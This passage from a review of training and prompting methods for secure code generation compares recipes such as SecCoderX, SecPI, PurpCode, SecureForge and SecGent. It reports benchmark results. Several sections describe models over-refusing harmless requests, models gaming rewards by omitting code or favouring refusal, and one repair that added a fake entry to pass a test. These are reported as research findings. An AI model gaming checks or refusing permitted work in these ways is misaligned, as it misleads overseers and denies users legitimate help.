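Training was less successful at producing refusals. On CyberSecEval's malicious requests, the trained model still had a maliciousness score of 39.4%. Adding a separate classifier of user intent reduced the score to 12.2% and left the vulnerable code ratio unchanged.

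### Repeated attack and patching

Zeng, Dabas and colleagues at Virginia Tech built Hokie Tokie for the same contest and won its second tournament. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to repeated rounds of attack and repair. The final data contain 45,239 examples for secure coding, 16,695 for refusing malicious requests and 55,374 for general usefulness.

In the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote paired examples for about a hundred weakness types from CodeGuru's documentation. After training, Zeng and colleagues looked for requests that still produced flawed code. Some came from rival teams in the contest and others from automated attackers, including one that starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Claude then edited only the lines that CodeGuru had flagged, and CodeGuru checked the program again. They repeated these steps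 until CodeGuru found no flaws. The repaired conversations became training data for the next round.

The team also used the model's failures to generate new attacks. Claude extracted 983 tactics, such as spreading a request over several messages, from conversations in which the model had written vulnerable code. It then combined tactics from different conversations into new dialogues with secure answers. More than half of the secure coding examples came from some kind of simulated attack, so the data reflect the model's weaknesses more closely than a fixed list of CWEs would.

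Each of the first two columns after the starting model shows a further round of fine-tuning:

| | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 with DPO | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code on risky tasks | 27.8% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Malicious code on direct request | 77.0% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Score on harmless requests after a malicious conversation | 98.3% | 71.1% | 59.3% | 76.3% | 96.6% |
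| Score on general coding tasks | 48.2% | 50.8% | 63.8% | 66.2% | 65.0% |

By the second round, the model refused nearly all direct malicious requests, but its score on harmless requests that followed a malicious conversation had fallen by 39 points. AlquistCoder had the same problem, with its first DPO version refusing 36.5% of such requests. Kobza and colleagues made preference pairs to correct this, and the next version refused 1.7%. Zeng and colleagues created examples by changing a malicious request as little as possible to make it legitimate. For instance, they turned a request for ransomware into a question about how such attacks work and how to limit the damage.

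Refusals, like empty programs, also lower the vulnerable code ratio. Zeng and colleagues believe that they account for some of CodeLlama-70B's low vulnerability scores.

They also found that models that were better at refusing tended to be worse at writing secure code. Their final system therefore uses two models, both trained on all the data, with extra copies of the refusal examples for one and of the secure coding examples for the other. The refusal model starts answering first. If its first 100 tokens contain a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", the user gets a standard refusal. Otherwise, the secure coding model answers. This rule is crude, since a helpful answer could also say that a list "cannot" be empty.

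The final system did well on both aims and recovered on harmless requests. But it used more training data as well as a second model, and Zeng and colleagues did not try a single model with the same data. It scored 73.8% on HumanEval, compared with 87.8% for the second-round model, but lost less than two points on MBPP, a similar test.

*SecureLion*, by Peng, Zhao and colleagues, describes another contest entry, which uses a separate model to analyse the user's intent. All three teams used refusal data or intent analysis alongside secure coding data, but none relied on a single model for both aims. For a developer who only wants fewer flaws in honest users' code, adding refusals to the training data risks over-refusal with no clear benefit.

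The table below compares the sources, oracles and losses for secure coding in each recipe. The entry for AlquistCoder describes the contest version.

| Recipe | Source of flaws | Source of fixes | Oracle for the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexaCoder | Three older models | GPT-4 | CodeQL | Fine-tuning on changed tokens |
| ProSec | Target model | Target model | Static analyser | SimPO |
| DiSCo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | CodeQL and Bandit | Fine-tuning, then LPO |
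| Secure-Instruct, pairs | GPT-4o and Claude | GPT-4o and Claude | CodeQL and SonarQube | SafeCoder's loss |
| Secure-Instruct, secure only | None | GPT-4o and Claude write secure code directly | CodeQL and SonarQube | Fine-tuning |
| AlquistCoder | Mistral Large 2, Claude and the target model | Claude | CodeGuru | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
| Hokie Tokie | Claude and the target model under attack | Claude | CodeGuru | Fine-tuning, with DPO in one intermediate version |

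## The case for reinforcement learning and security reasoning

HexaCoder, ProSec and most related methods train a model on programs collected before training starts. Other researchers think this limits what the model can learn, because it may imitate the repairs it has seen without learning to avoid the same flaws elsewhere.

Some propose reinforcement learning and security reasoning as alternatives to methods such as ProSec and HexaCoder. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and is rewarded for good ones, so it learns from its current mistakes, and any secure solution can earn the reward. In security reasoning, the model learns to consider possible attacks before it writes code. Both approaches address limitations that Xu and colleagues acknowledge in ProSec. Supporters expect them to work on a wider range of weaknesses and to break less code.

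### SecCoderX: tasks from real vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues published SecCoderX in February 2026. They started from datasets that other researchers had built for vulnerability detection. These contain real flawed functions, each labelled with a CWE, but not the tasks that led someone to write them. SecCoderX supplies the tasks:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a flawed function and proposes five or ten software projects in which similar code might occur.
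2. SecCoderX picks C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python at random for each project.
3. The language model writes a coding task that fits the project and is likely to lead a programmer into the same weakness.

One of the original functions reads a default folder from a server's settings and can follow a link to a file it should not access (CWE-59). Gemini turned it into an automated build system, a deployment tool and an audio editor that loads plugins. The build system then became a Python task of creating a folder for finished files inside a given workspace. In total, the pipeline produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs.

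Training on these tasks requires a way to check thousands of new programs at every step. Wu and colleagues rejected static analysers because they are slow, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often need code that compiles. They instead trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which was also more accurate than the analysers in their tests. They first fine-tuned it on 37,000 labelled programs with explanations by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Fine-tuning on the labels without the explanations made the model worse at detecting weaknesses than it was before training.

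Every SecCoderX task comes with the CWE it is meant to induce. The reward model receives that CWE along with the program, so it can check for one suspected weakness instead of searching for all of them. This raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0% to 67.9%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, was 59.4%, and its recall, the share of flawed programs that it catches, was 81.2%.

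### Scoring three answers

A reward for security alone would favour empty programs. Unit tests would prevent this, but writing them for 24,000 tasks would cost too much. SecCoderX therefore compares each new answer with a reference, which is the answer the original model gave before training. The reward has four parts:

- **Security:** 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability, otherwise 0.
- **Length:** 1 if the line count is between 30% below and 50% above the reference, −0.5 if the answer is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
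- **Similarity:** a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference's syntax tree reappears in the answer. A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, and this comparison ignores the names of variables and functions.
- **Format:** 1 if the answer is in a marked code block, otherwise 0.

They combine as follows:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

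Suppose the reference has 20 lines and contains a flaw. The table scores three possible answers, assuming that the reward model judges each correctly and that the fix has a similarity of 0.8:

| | Empty code | Good fix | Unchanged flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0 | 24 | 20 |
| Format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Length | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Security × length × (1 + similarity) | −4 | 3.6 | 0 |
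| Reward | −3 | 7.6 | 2 |

Empty code counts as secure but scores below the flawed program. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares answers to the same task by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The results are about −1.2 for the empty program, 1.2 for the fix and 0 for the flawed program. Training would make the fix more likely and the empty program less likely, and would have almost no direct effect on the flawed one. In practice, SecCoderX compares ten answers per task.

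The thresholds also penalize some good fixes. In HexaCoder's data, the repair of the doubling function lengthened it from 6 nonblank lines to 12. A fix that lengthened the code this much would score between −3 and −7, with the lowest scores going to fixes that keep most of the original structure. Leaving the integer overflow in place would score 2. The problem is worst for short functions, because a few added checks increase their length by a large proportion.

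A program can also earn a high reward without working. One that replaces the user's input with a constant, like ProSec's example that always lists the same directory, has no security flaw and may keep its length and most of its structure. With a similarity of 0.9, it would score 7.8, slightly more than the good fix in the table. The length and similarity rewards discourage large changes, but a small change can break a program.

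### What SecCoderX gained

Wu and colleagues tested three models on CyberSecEval and CWEval. They report an Effective Safety Rate, which is the programs' average functionality score with every insecure program counted as zero. Their method raised this rate from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it for all three. The "approximately 10%" improvement in the abstract is relative and corresponds to absolute gains of 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

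Only CWEval measures functionality by running the code. CodeLlama's rate there fell by about a point, while the larger Qwen model gained 1.4 points and the smaller one 3.9. Each model answered each of the 119 tasks once, so a change of one point is about one task. A language model judged functionality on CyberSecEval, where the gains were 3 to 5 points.

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

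| Change from the full reward, in points | Programs judged secure | Functionality | Effective Safety Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without security | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Without length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Without similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Without format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

Removing the security reward undid nearly all the improvement in security, so the reward model provides useful guidance. Removing the length reward did almost as much damage. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limit keeps the search close to the original program, where a small patch is easier to find. The similarity reward protects functionality but reduces security somewhat, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

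### SecPI: reasoning about security unprompted

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trains models that already reason at length before they answer. Such models can avoid many flaws when a user tells them to think about security, but often fail to otherwise. In one example, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page, and left the name unescaped. When given a general request for secure code, it removed the spaces around the name, which does nothing to stop an attack. After SecPI training, it identified the risk of cross-site scripting and escaped the name without a reminder.

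The training data come from ordinary programming problems:

1. A language model goes through a tenth of KodCode, a public collection of 487,000 synthetic coding problems, and keeps those whose solutions could contain a weakness. This leaves 1,327 problems, all in Python.
2. DeepSeek's R1, a stronger reasoning model, solves each problem. Its prompt has it list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and then check and revise the draft.
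3. Wang and colleagues remove that prompt and fine-tune the target model to produce R1's reasoning and code from the problem alone.

The pipeline needs no flawed programs and does not check R1's solutions with an analyser or tests. Generating the data and training a model with 32 billion parameters cost less than 100 US dollars.

The table shows results before and after training, with ordinary coding ability measured on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen and Llama models are reasoning versions.

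| | Secure-and-functional rate, CWEval | Working programs that are secure, CWEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 46.9% → 54.1% | 63.4% → 85.2% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Llama 70B | 40.8% → 49.2% | 60.9% → 79.8% | 53.8% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 29.6% → 37.1% | 53.7% → 75.4% | 52.0% → 45.0% |

These are substantial gains on a test that requires working code, but all four models also wrote fewer working programs. For QwQ, the share of programs that work (the first column divided by the second) fell from about 84% to 71%. The share that worked but were insecure fell from 36% to 9% of all its programs. About half of that drop corresponds to an increase in secure working programs, and the other half to an increase in programs that don't work. For the other three models, the share of working programs on CWEval fell by roughly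 5 to 11 points.

Prompting alone achieved much of the same effect. With the structured security prompt, the untrained QwQ reached a secure-and-functional rate of 60.7%, 1.5 points below the trained model's, and its LiveCodeBench score did not change. Training had a clearer advantage on BaxBench, where the model must write a complete web backend, which is then attacked. Training raised QwQ's secure-and-functional rate there from 18.4% to 22.0%, while the prompt made no difference.

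Wang and colleagues also tried giving R1 the correct CWEs for each problem. Training QwQ on the resulting solutions worked much worse than training it on solutions R1 wrote without the CWEs, even though including the CWEs in the prompt gave the untrained QwQ its best results. R1 had treated the CWEs as requirements and skipped the search for weaknesses, so QwQ could not learn that search from R1's reasoning.

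Training QwQ with SecPI on KodCode problems that were not relevant to security still raised its secure-and-functional rate by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0 for relevant ones. Training on standalone competition puzzles lowered the rate by 2.3 points. A good part of SecPI's gain therefore seems to come from a general habit of checking for weaknesses. ProSec could not use most of the KodCode problems that were not relevant to security, because it needs a flawed program to make a training pair.

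### Weaknesses absent from training

Of the earlier methods, DiSCo showed the clearest gain on weakness types outside its training data, though overlap between CWE numbers may explain part of it. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by sorting related CWEs into two broad groups. One covers injection, including cross-site scripting and command injection. The other covers memory safety, including buffer overflows, integer overflows and excessive memory use. They trained QwQ only on problems whose weaknesses all belonged to one group, then tested it on the other:

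| Trained on | Tested on | Gain in secure-and-functional rate | Gain in share of working programs that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | +8.9 points | +26.0 points |
| Memory safety | Injection | +24.8 points | +39.3 points |

These numbers are reported carelessly in the paper. The abstract gives the first gain as 9.9, and the final scores printed beside the gains seem to be in the wrong rows. They show a secure-and-functional rate higher than the share of working programs that are secure, which is impossible. The gains themselves are consistent with the rest of the results.

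This is the best evidence that security training can carry over to unfamiliar weaknesses. It probably carries over through the habit of listing possible weaknesses, together with knowledge that QwQ already had. The split also controlled only the problems, not which weaknesses came up in R1's reasoning. R1's reasoning about an injection problem may have mentioned memory errors before ruling them out, which would have taught QwQ to consider them.

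SecPI's training also carried over to programming languages other than Python, raising the four models' secure-and-functional rates on CWEval tasks in those languages by 4.5 to 14.0 points.

These results support training on security reasoning, but they do not show that fixed datasets are a problem. SecPI uses ordinary fine-tuning on 1,327 fixed examples and no reinforcement learning.

### PurpCode: learning rules, then practising them

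*PurpCode*, by Jiawei Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, combines reinforcement learning with security reasoning. It also trains models to refuse malicious requests. Liu's team won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge.

In the first stage, called rule learning, the model receives general safety guidelines and an explanation of the weakness each prompt tends to induce, then answers the prompt eight times. For a task that loads a YAML file, for example, the model should mention improper input validation in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load`. Automatic checks discard bad answers, and the model then trains on one that passed. The training examples keep a short safety reminder but omit the explanation of the weakness.

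The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts, 78,000 of them about secure code. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser checks the code for flaws, unit tests check answers to ordinary coding problems, and a language model judges whether the target model has refused a harmless question. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without the first stage was ineffective because the model did not reason well enough about security to begin with.

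Liu and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise. The model learned to leave out code, because an answer with no code is always secure. They changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. This still favours caution, because a model with less than an 80% chance of writing secure code for a task would get a higher average reward by refusing. The ordinary coding problems and harmless security questions discourage refusals, and the finished model rarely refused legitimate requests.

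PurpCode-32B wrote secure code for 94.8% of CodeLMSec prompts, while the best of the five general-purpose models in the comparison reached 78.1%. On CyberSecEval, it reached 80.8%, compared with 72.3% for the next best model. The oracle for the CyberSecEval results was CodeGuru, which was also the oracle during training.

A smaller experiment is more useful for comparing methods, because every version starts from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

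| | Secure code, CyberSecEval | Secure code, CodeLMSec | Secure-and-functional rate, CWEval in Python | HumanEval+ pass@1 | MBPP+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 39.6% | 48.0% | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| SafeCoder | 74.4% | 97.9% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| ProSec | 75.5% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 82.3% | 70.9% |
| Rule learning | 68.2% | 54.7% | 52.0% | 81.1% | 64.0% |
| Rule learning and reinforcement learning | 76.6% | 98.4% | 52.0% | 82.4% | 66.4% |

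Reinforcement learning raised the CodeLMSec score from 54.7% to 98.4%, but the CWEval score did not change. A high CodeLMSec score can be misleading, because SafeCoder scored almost as high, yet only a fifth of its CWEval programs were both secure and functional. ProSec kept its scores on ordinary coding problems and came first on CWEval, though probably by only one task, since the CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks. This comparison does not support the claim that training on fixed pairs necessarily sacrifices more functionality.

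Wang and colleagues also tested PurpCode on CWEval in several languages. Its secure-and-functional rate was 30.9%, compared with 54.1% for the Qwen 32B model they trained with SecPI. Qwen 32B had already scored 46.9% before that training, so most of the difference comes from the choice of starting model.

### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX and PurpCode reward a program as a whole, although a vulnerability may depend on a single line. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to mark the tokens that make a program secure. Each marked token receives a small reward, and any vulnerability reduces the reward for every token in the program.

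On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's secure-and-functional rate was 28.9% before training, 26.9% after conventional reinforcement learning and 38.5% after reinforcement learning with token rewards. In Python, the figures were 45.0%, 45.8% and 54.2%. Training on fresh attempts was evidently not enough by itself to produce a clear gain. As with the localised loss used on DiSCo, concentrating on the tokens that matter made a large difference.

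Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, report only a small pilot, which tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. The best version wrote only one program that passed any test. Bandit flagged nothing, so the study provides no evidence about security.

### Similar tasks and imperfect rewards

These methods resemble ProSec more than the contrast between fixed pairs and fresh attempts suggests, because they also depend on synthetic data. SecCoderX's instructions for writing tasks are close to ProSec's, including the ban on mentioning the weakness or requesting unsafe code. The resulting tasks can also have the same faults. For example, SecCoderX's build system task tells the programmer to reject any path that leads outside the workspace, which gives away much of the answer. PurpCode generates its security prompts from flawed code, some of it synthetic, and Quan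 and colleagues use synthetic prompts and repairs checked by CodeQL. Poor tasks would harm all three methods, as they would harm ProSec.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable reward, and SecCoderX's reward model makes many errors. Vulnerability detection datasets usually pair each flawed function with its patched version. If half of the test programs are therefore safe, the reward model's average precision and recall imply that it flags about 81 of every 100 flawed programs and 56 of every 100 safe ones. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7%, about a point below the reward model's. The task is hard for larger models too, with GPT-4.1 scoring 66.3%. Random errors partly average out over thousands of answers, but the model being trained can learn to exploit a consistent error.

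*SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, warns that reinforcement learning of this kind "can reward any artifact that avoids a checker". It recommends training models on how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation and which small edit blocks it without breaking the functional tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, found cases where models trained by reinforcement learning produced trivial code to satisfy an automatic measure.

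Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models in the same way with different security rewards, and took the other half of the reward from unit tests. One security reward came from a static analyser and another from a learned model, though not SecCoderX's. Their own system, FALCON, runs attack scripts against each program and applies fixed rules to what happens, such as a crash or an unauthorised command. The table gives the secure-and-functional rate on separate tests:

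| Source of security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

When the reward came from the analyser or the learned model alone, the smaller target model's reward kept rising during training, but the rate at which it wrote code that was both secure and functional eventually fell. Combining these two rewards did not help, but combining either with FALCON did. An imperfect reward can therefore still be useful when combined with one based on what the program does.

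Le and colleagues also found that judging a program from its source code is much harder than judging a record of what it did. On CWEval, GPT-5.2 judged 61% of cases correctly from the source code and 88% from the records, while FALCON's fixed rules judged 97.5% correctly. However, those rules can only judge attacks that someone has thought to run. During training, FALCON reuses attack scripts prepared in advance, so a model may learn to withstand those scripts and remain vulnerable to others.

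## The case for checking code at generation time instead

All the methods described so far change a model's weights, which most customers of the strongest models cannot do. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but not for every model. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) could not fine-tune GPT-5 for *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* because OpenAI still did not offer this in November 2026. A customer who does retrain a model has to repeat the work when a better one appears a few months later.

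Other researchers therefore leave the weights unchanged and instead give the model better instructions or check its code as it writes. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *SecureForge* because they think methods like ProSec risk making a model worse at coding, and because customers may not have access to a model's weights. The second reason applies only to those customers, since the companies that build the models could add a stage like ProSec's to their own training, and anyone with the hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public.

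### ProSec against repeated repair

Xu and colleagues compared ProSec with the simplest alternative. Without training Phi3-mini further, they ran a static analyser on each program it wrote and had it repair any that were flagged. They repeated this until the analyser found nothing or they reached the limit on rounds.

| Phi3-mini | Vulnerable code ratio |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no repair | 40.8% |
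| Untrained, up to 3 rounds of repair | 31.4% |
| Untrained, up to 5 rounds | 26.3% |
| Untrained, up to 10 rounds | 19.4% |
| Trained with ProSec, no repair | 25.0% |

The figures are lower than in ProSec's main results because this comparison used a random subset of the test tasks.

Repairing code at generation time took more than five rounds to overtake ProSec. Xu and colleagues object that a coding tool would have to run the analyser on every request and might have to query the model several times. The delay could disrupt an assistant that completes code as the programmer types.

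However, few requests need extra model calls. The figures imply that each of the first five rounds repaired about 8% of the programs that were still flagged. At that rate, 100 requests with a limit of five rounds would take about 170 extra model calls, all for the 41 programs flagged at the start. The other 59 would need only one run of the analyser. These tasks also come from a test that tends to elicit flaws. Xu and colleagues found flagged code only about 0.7% of the time on ordinary coding tasks, so far fewer of those requests would need repair.

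Phi3-mini is also a very weak repairer, with a success rate of 8% per round. In HexaCoder's pipeline, GPT-4 repaired 87% of flawed programs at its first attempt. The flaws and the analyser were different, but a stronger model would probably need far fewer rounds, so Phi3-mini is an unfavourable test of repeated repair.

A repair loop also identifies the programs it has failed to fix, so a tool can warn the user about them. Training with ProSec alone provides no such warning. However, the comparison counts only flagged programs, so it would miss other errors, which a weak model could introduce in any of the ten rounds of repair.

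Xu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. A trained model should need fewer rounds, and the analyser can catch insecure code that the model still writes. They leave testing the combination to future work.

### SecureForge: a better system prompt

Asking a model for secure code takes even less work than repairing insecure code. Einstein and colleagues asked frontier models for secure, production-ready Python code and told them which weaknesses to avoid. Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs, and 12.7% of all programs were flagged despite passing their unit tests.

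For each of 25 weakness types, the team kept only tasks that had already led a model to write flagged code, so the 23% does not estimate how often these models write flawed code in everyday use. In 22 (11%) of 203 real tasks that programmers had given to coding agents, the agents introduced at least one new flagged weakness.

Their remedy, SecureForge, improves the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's request. It works as follows:

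1. A language model turns examples from MITRE's catalogue into harmless coding tasks. SecureForge keeps the tasks for which the target model writes code that Semgrep flags.
2. A language model rephrases these tasks repeatedly to produce a large and varied set.
3. An optimiser called GEPA tries out system prompts on this set. GPT-5.4 reads which lines Semgrep flagged and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the prompts that lead to the fewest flags and repeats the process.

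SecureForge's first two steps resemble ProSec's search for instructions that lead a model to write vulnerable code. SecureForge then uses the model's mistakes to write a better prompt, while ProSec uses them to adjust the model's weights.

The second step uses a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which explores a large set of possibilities through a chain of small random changes. If x is the current task and x′ a rephrased version, the chain moves to x′ with probability

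min(1, p_fail(x′) / p_fail(x))

Here p_fail is the estimated chance that the target model's code for a task is vulnerable. If that chance is 60% for the current task and 30% for the new version, the chain moves to the new version half the time. If it is 90% for the new version, the chain always moves. Each new version starts from the last accepted one, so the tasks become more varied while still tending to elicit flaws. This method was up to twice as successful at finding new problem tasks as rephrasing the original each time.

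The optimised prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48% on new tasks, and the share of programs that passed their unit tests hardly changed. On the real tasks, which played no part in the optimisation, the share of programs that passed their tests with nothing flagged rose by up to 13.5%. Two weaknesses, code injection and missing authentication, did not improve. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not capture. Semgrep supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to its rules.

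A prompt optimised for one model may not work for another, so a developer who changes models may have to repeat the optimisation. Einstein and colleagues give the cost as about 150 US dollars per model, although the 50 million tokens they mention would cost 750 dollars at their stated price. Either sum is small for a company that sells software.

Better prompts also reduce the number of retries needed to repair code. Einstein and colleagues sent flagged programs back to the GPT models, along with the line numbers of the flaws. A few retries with the optimised prompt gave better results than 30 with any of the ordinary prompts.

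### SecGent: advice and tests for each task

A system prompt gives the same advice for every task, while retrieval systems look up advice for the task at hand. RESCUE gives the model security guidelines and code examples, and CodeGuarder gives it explanations of past vulnerabilities with flawed and patched code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) introduces SecGent, which retrieves only written descriptions of weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue and adds tests.

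Retrieval is difficult because a task description seldom mentions the weakness that the code might contain. For example, a request to write a log entry does not mention forged line breaks. SecGent therefore has a language model draft an insecure solution, then uses the draft to search 944 catalogue entries, which another model call has rewritten in programmers' terms. A final step ranks the results. Together, these steps placed the right weakness in the top five for 89.1% of CWEval tasks, up from 47.1%.

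SecGent then proceeds as follows:

1. A testing agent reads the task and the five weaknesses. It writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists.
2. A coding agent writes the program from the same information, without seeing the tests.
3. SecGent runs the tests and returns any failures to the coding agent, which gets up to two attempts at repair. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes every test that version passed.

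The table shows first-answer results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, whose tests were not used in the repairs. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 84.7% | 81.2% | 3.5% |
| CodeGuarder | 72.8% | 69.6% | 3.2% |
| SecGent without test feedback | 90.6% | 89.4% | 1.2% |
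| SecGent | 92.8% | 92.1% | 0.7% |

Sonnet did well even with the simple prompt, which did not mention security. Only 3.5% of its programs worked but were insecure, compared with 13% to 28% for the flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

SecGent raised Sonnet's secure-and-functional rate by 10.9 points. About 8 of those points came from a higher share of working programs and about 3 from fewer security flaws in working programs. Most of the gain came before SecGent ran any tests.

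The four open-weight models in the study, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, had more room to improve in security. With the simple prompt, 29.2% of their working programs were insecure. SecGent raised the average share of their programs that were both secure and functional from 51.7% to 71.6%.

Retrieved advice can also do harm. Sonnet had a lower secure-and-functional rate with CodeGuarder than with the simple prompt, because more of its programs failed. General instructions to write secure code can also break programs. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks. Adding a request for security to the prompt raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The secure-and-functional rate rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, while SecGent reached 93.3%.

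SecGent's tests are sometimes wrong. In one case, Gemma-4 wrote a correct program that lists the contents of a directory, but the test also required the directory's own name in the output. The repair added a fake entry to pass the test. Of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept, 71 turned a failing program into one that was both secure and functional, and 11 did the reverse.

SecGent is also slower than a single query. One program can take up to nine model calls: four for retrieval, two for writing tests, one for the first version and two for repairs.

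### PRECEPT: lessons that last between sessions

When a tool repairs a program as it is written, the model does not change. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, running on the same open model, Qwen3.6. After seeing a failed security test, the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In later sessions, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

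General advice did not help much either. Giving the agents all 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lowered the rate only to 24.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

PRECEPT starts from published principles like these and revises them using the agent's failures. When the agent fails a training task, PRECEPT works out why and rewrites the relevant principle to state where it applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. It keeps a revision only if new runs suggest that it helps and the agent still writes working code about as often as it did without principles. The agent reads the relevant principles before each task.

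With these principles, the agents repeated the earlier type of mistake in 11.5% of attempts. On other new tasks, the share of their working code that was secure rose from 79.7–81.9% to 97.1–98.5%. The share of programs that were both secure and functional rose less, from 36.9–41.7% to 47.8–50.6%, because about half of the programs did not work, whether or not the agents had the principles.

Written principles can also transfer to a new model. Principles developed with Qwen3.6 raised the share of Mistral Medium 3.5's working code that was secure from 81.9% to 97.3%, although the share of its programs that worked fell by about two percentage points. This supports the argument that guidance suits a field where models change every few months.

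However, methods that leave the weights unchanged can still take a lot of computation. Developing the principles took between 35,600 and 46,400 runs per agent, which used roughly 11 to 18 billion input tokens. Reading the principles then about doubles the input for each task. ProSec's training, by comparison, ran on two GPUs and adds no computation to each request.

PRECEPT also failed on larger projects. Guo and colleagues had Codex add features to existing Python projects. Only 13.5% of its working code was secure, and giving it principles developed on similar tasks did not help (13.0%). Many of these tasks require knowing how a particular project enforces security. In the Jinja template engine, for instance, Codex escaped the values of HTML attributes, as the principles require, but the vulnerability was in the attributes' names. Codex also made most of its edits long after it had last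 read a principle. ProSec and HexaCoder may have the same difficulty, since their developers tested them only on short, self-contained programs.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on four models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 32 billion parameters. They used ten unfinished programs, each designed around one weakness, in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each model completed each program ten times, both unaided and with each of four methods:

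- a prompt that shows the model an insecure solution and tells it not to write code like that;
- a prompt with a short security checklist;
- a prompt that the model itself wrote in response to a request for instructions on secure coding;
- fine-tuning on secure code, with an ordinary prompt.

The table shows how much each method reduced the number of programs with a detected weakness, averaged over the four languages. CodeQL did most of the checking.

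| Reduction compared with unaided output | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure example | 22.5% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Security checklist | 42.8% | 27.5% | 37.3% | 30.8% |
| Model's own instructions | 54.0% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 67.8% |

Fine-tuning performed best for every model. Weighted by severity, weaknesses fell by about 76% to 83% with fine-tuning, compared with 53% to 69% with the best prompt. The paper's introduction describes fine-tuning's reduction as about 80% relative to the best prompt, but the baseline in the tables is unaided output.

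The comparison strongly favours fine-tuning, because the models were trained on secure solutions to the same ten programs used in the test. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach these models specific fixes, but not that the fixes carry over to new tasks. Even with this advantage, fine-tuning did no better in Python than the model's own instructions. Both gave a 77% reduction for GPT-4.1, while for o4-mini the instructions gave 85% and fine-tuning 80%.

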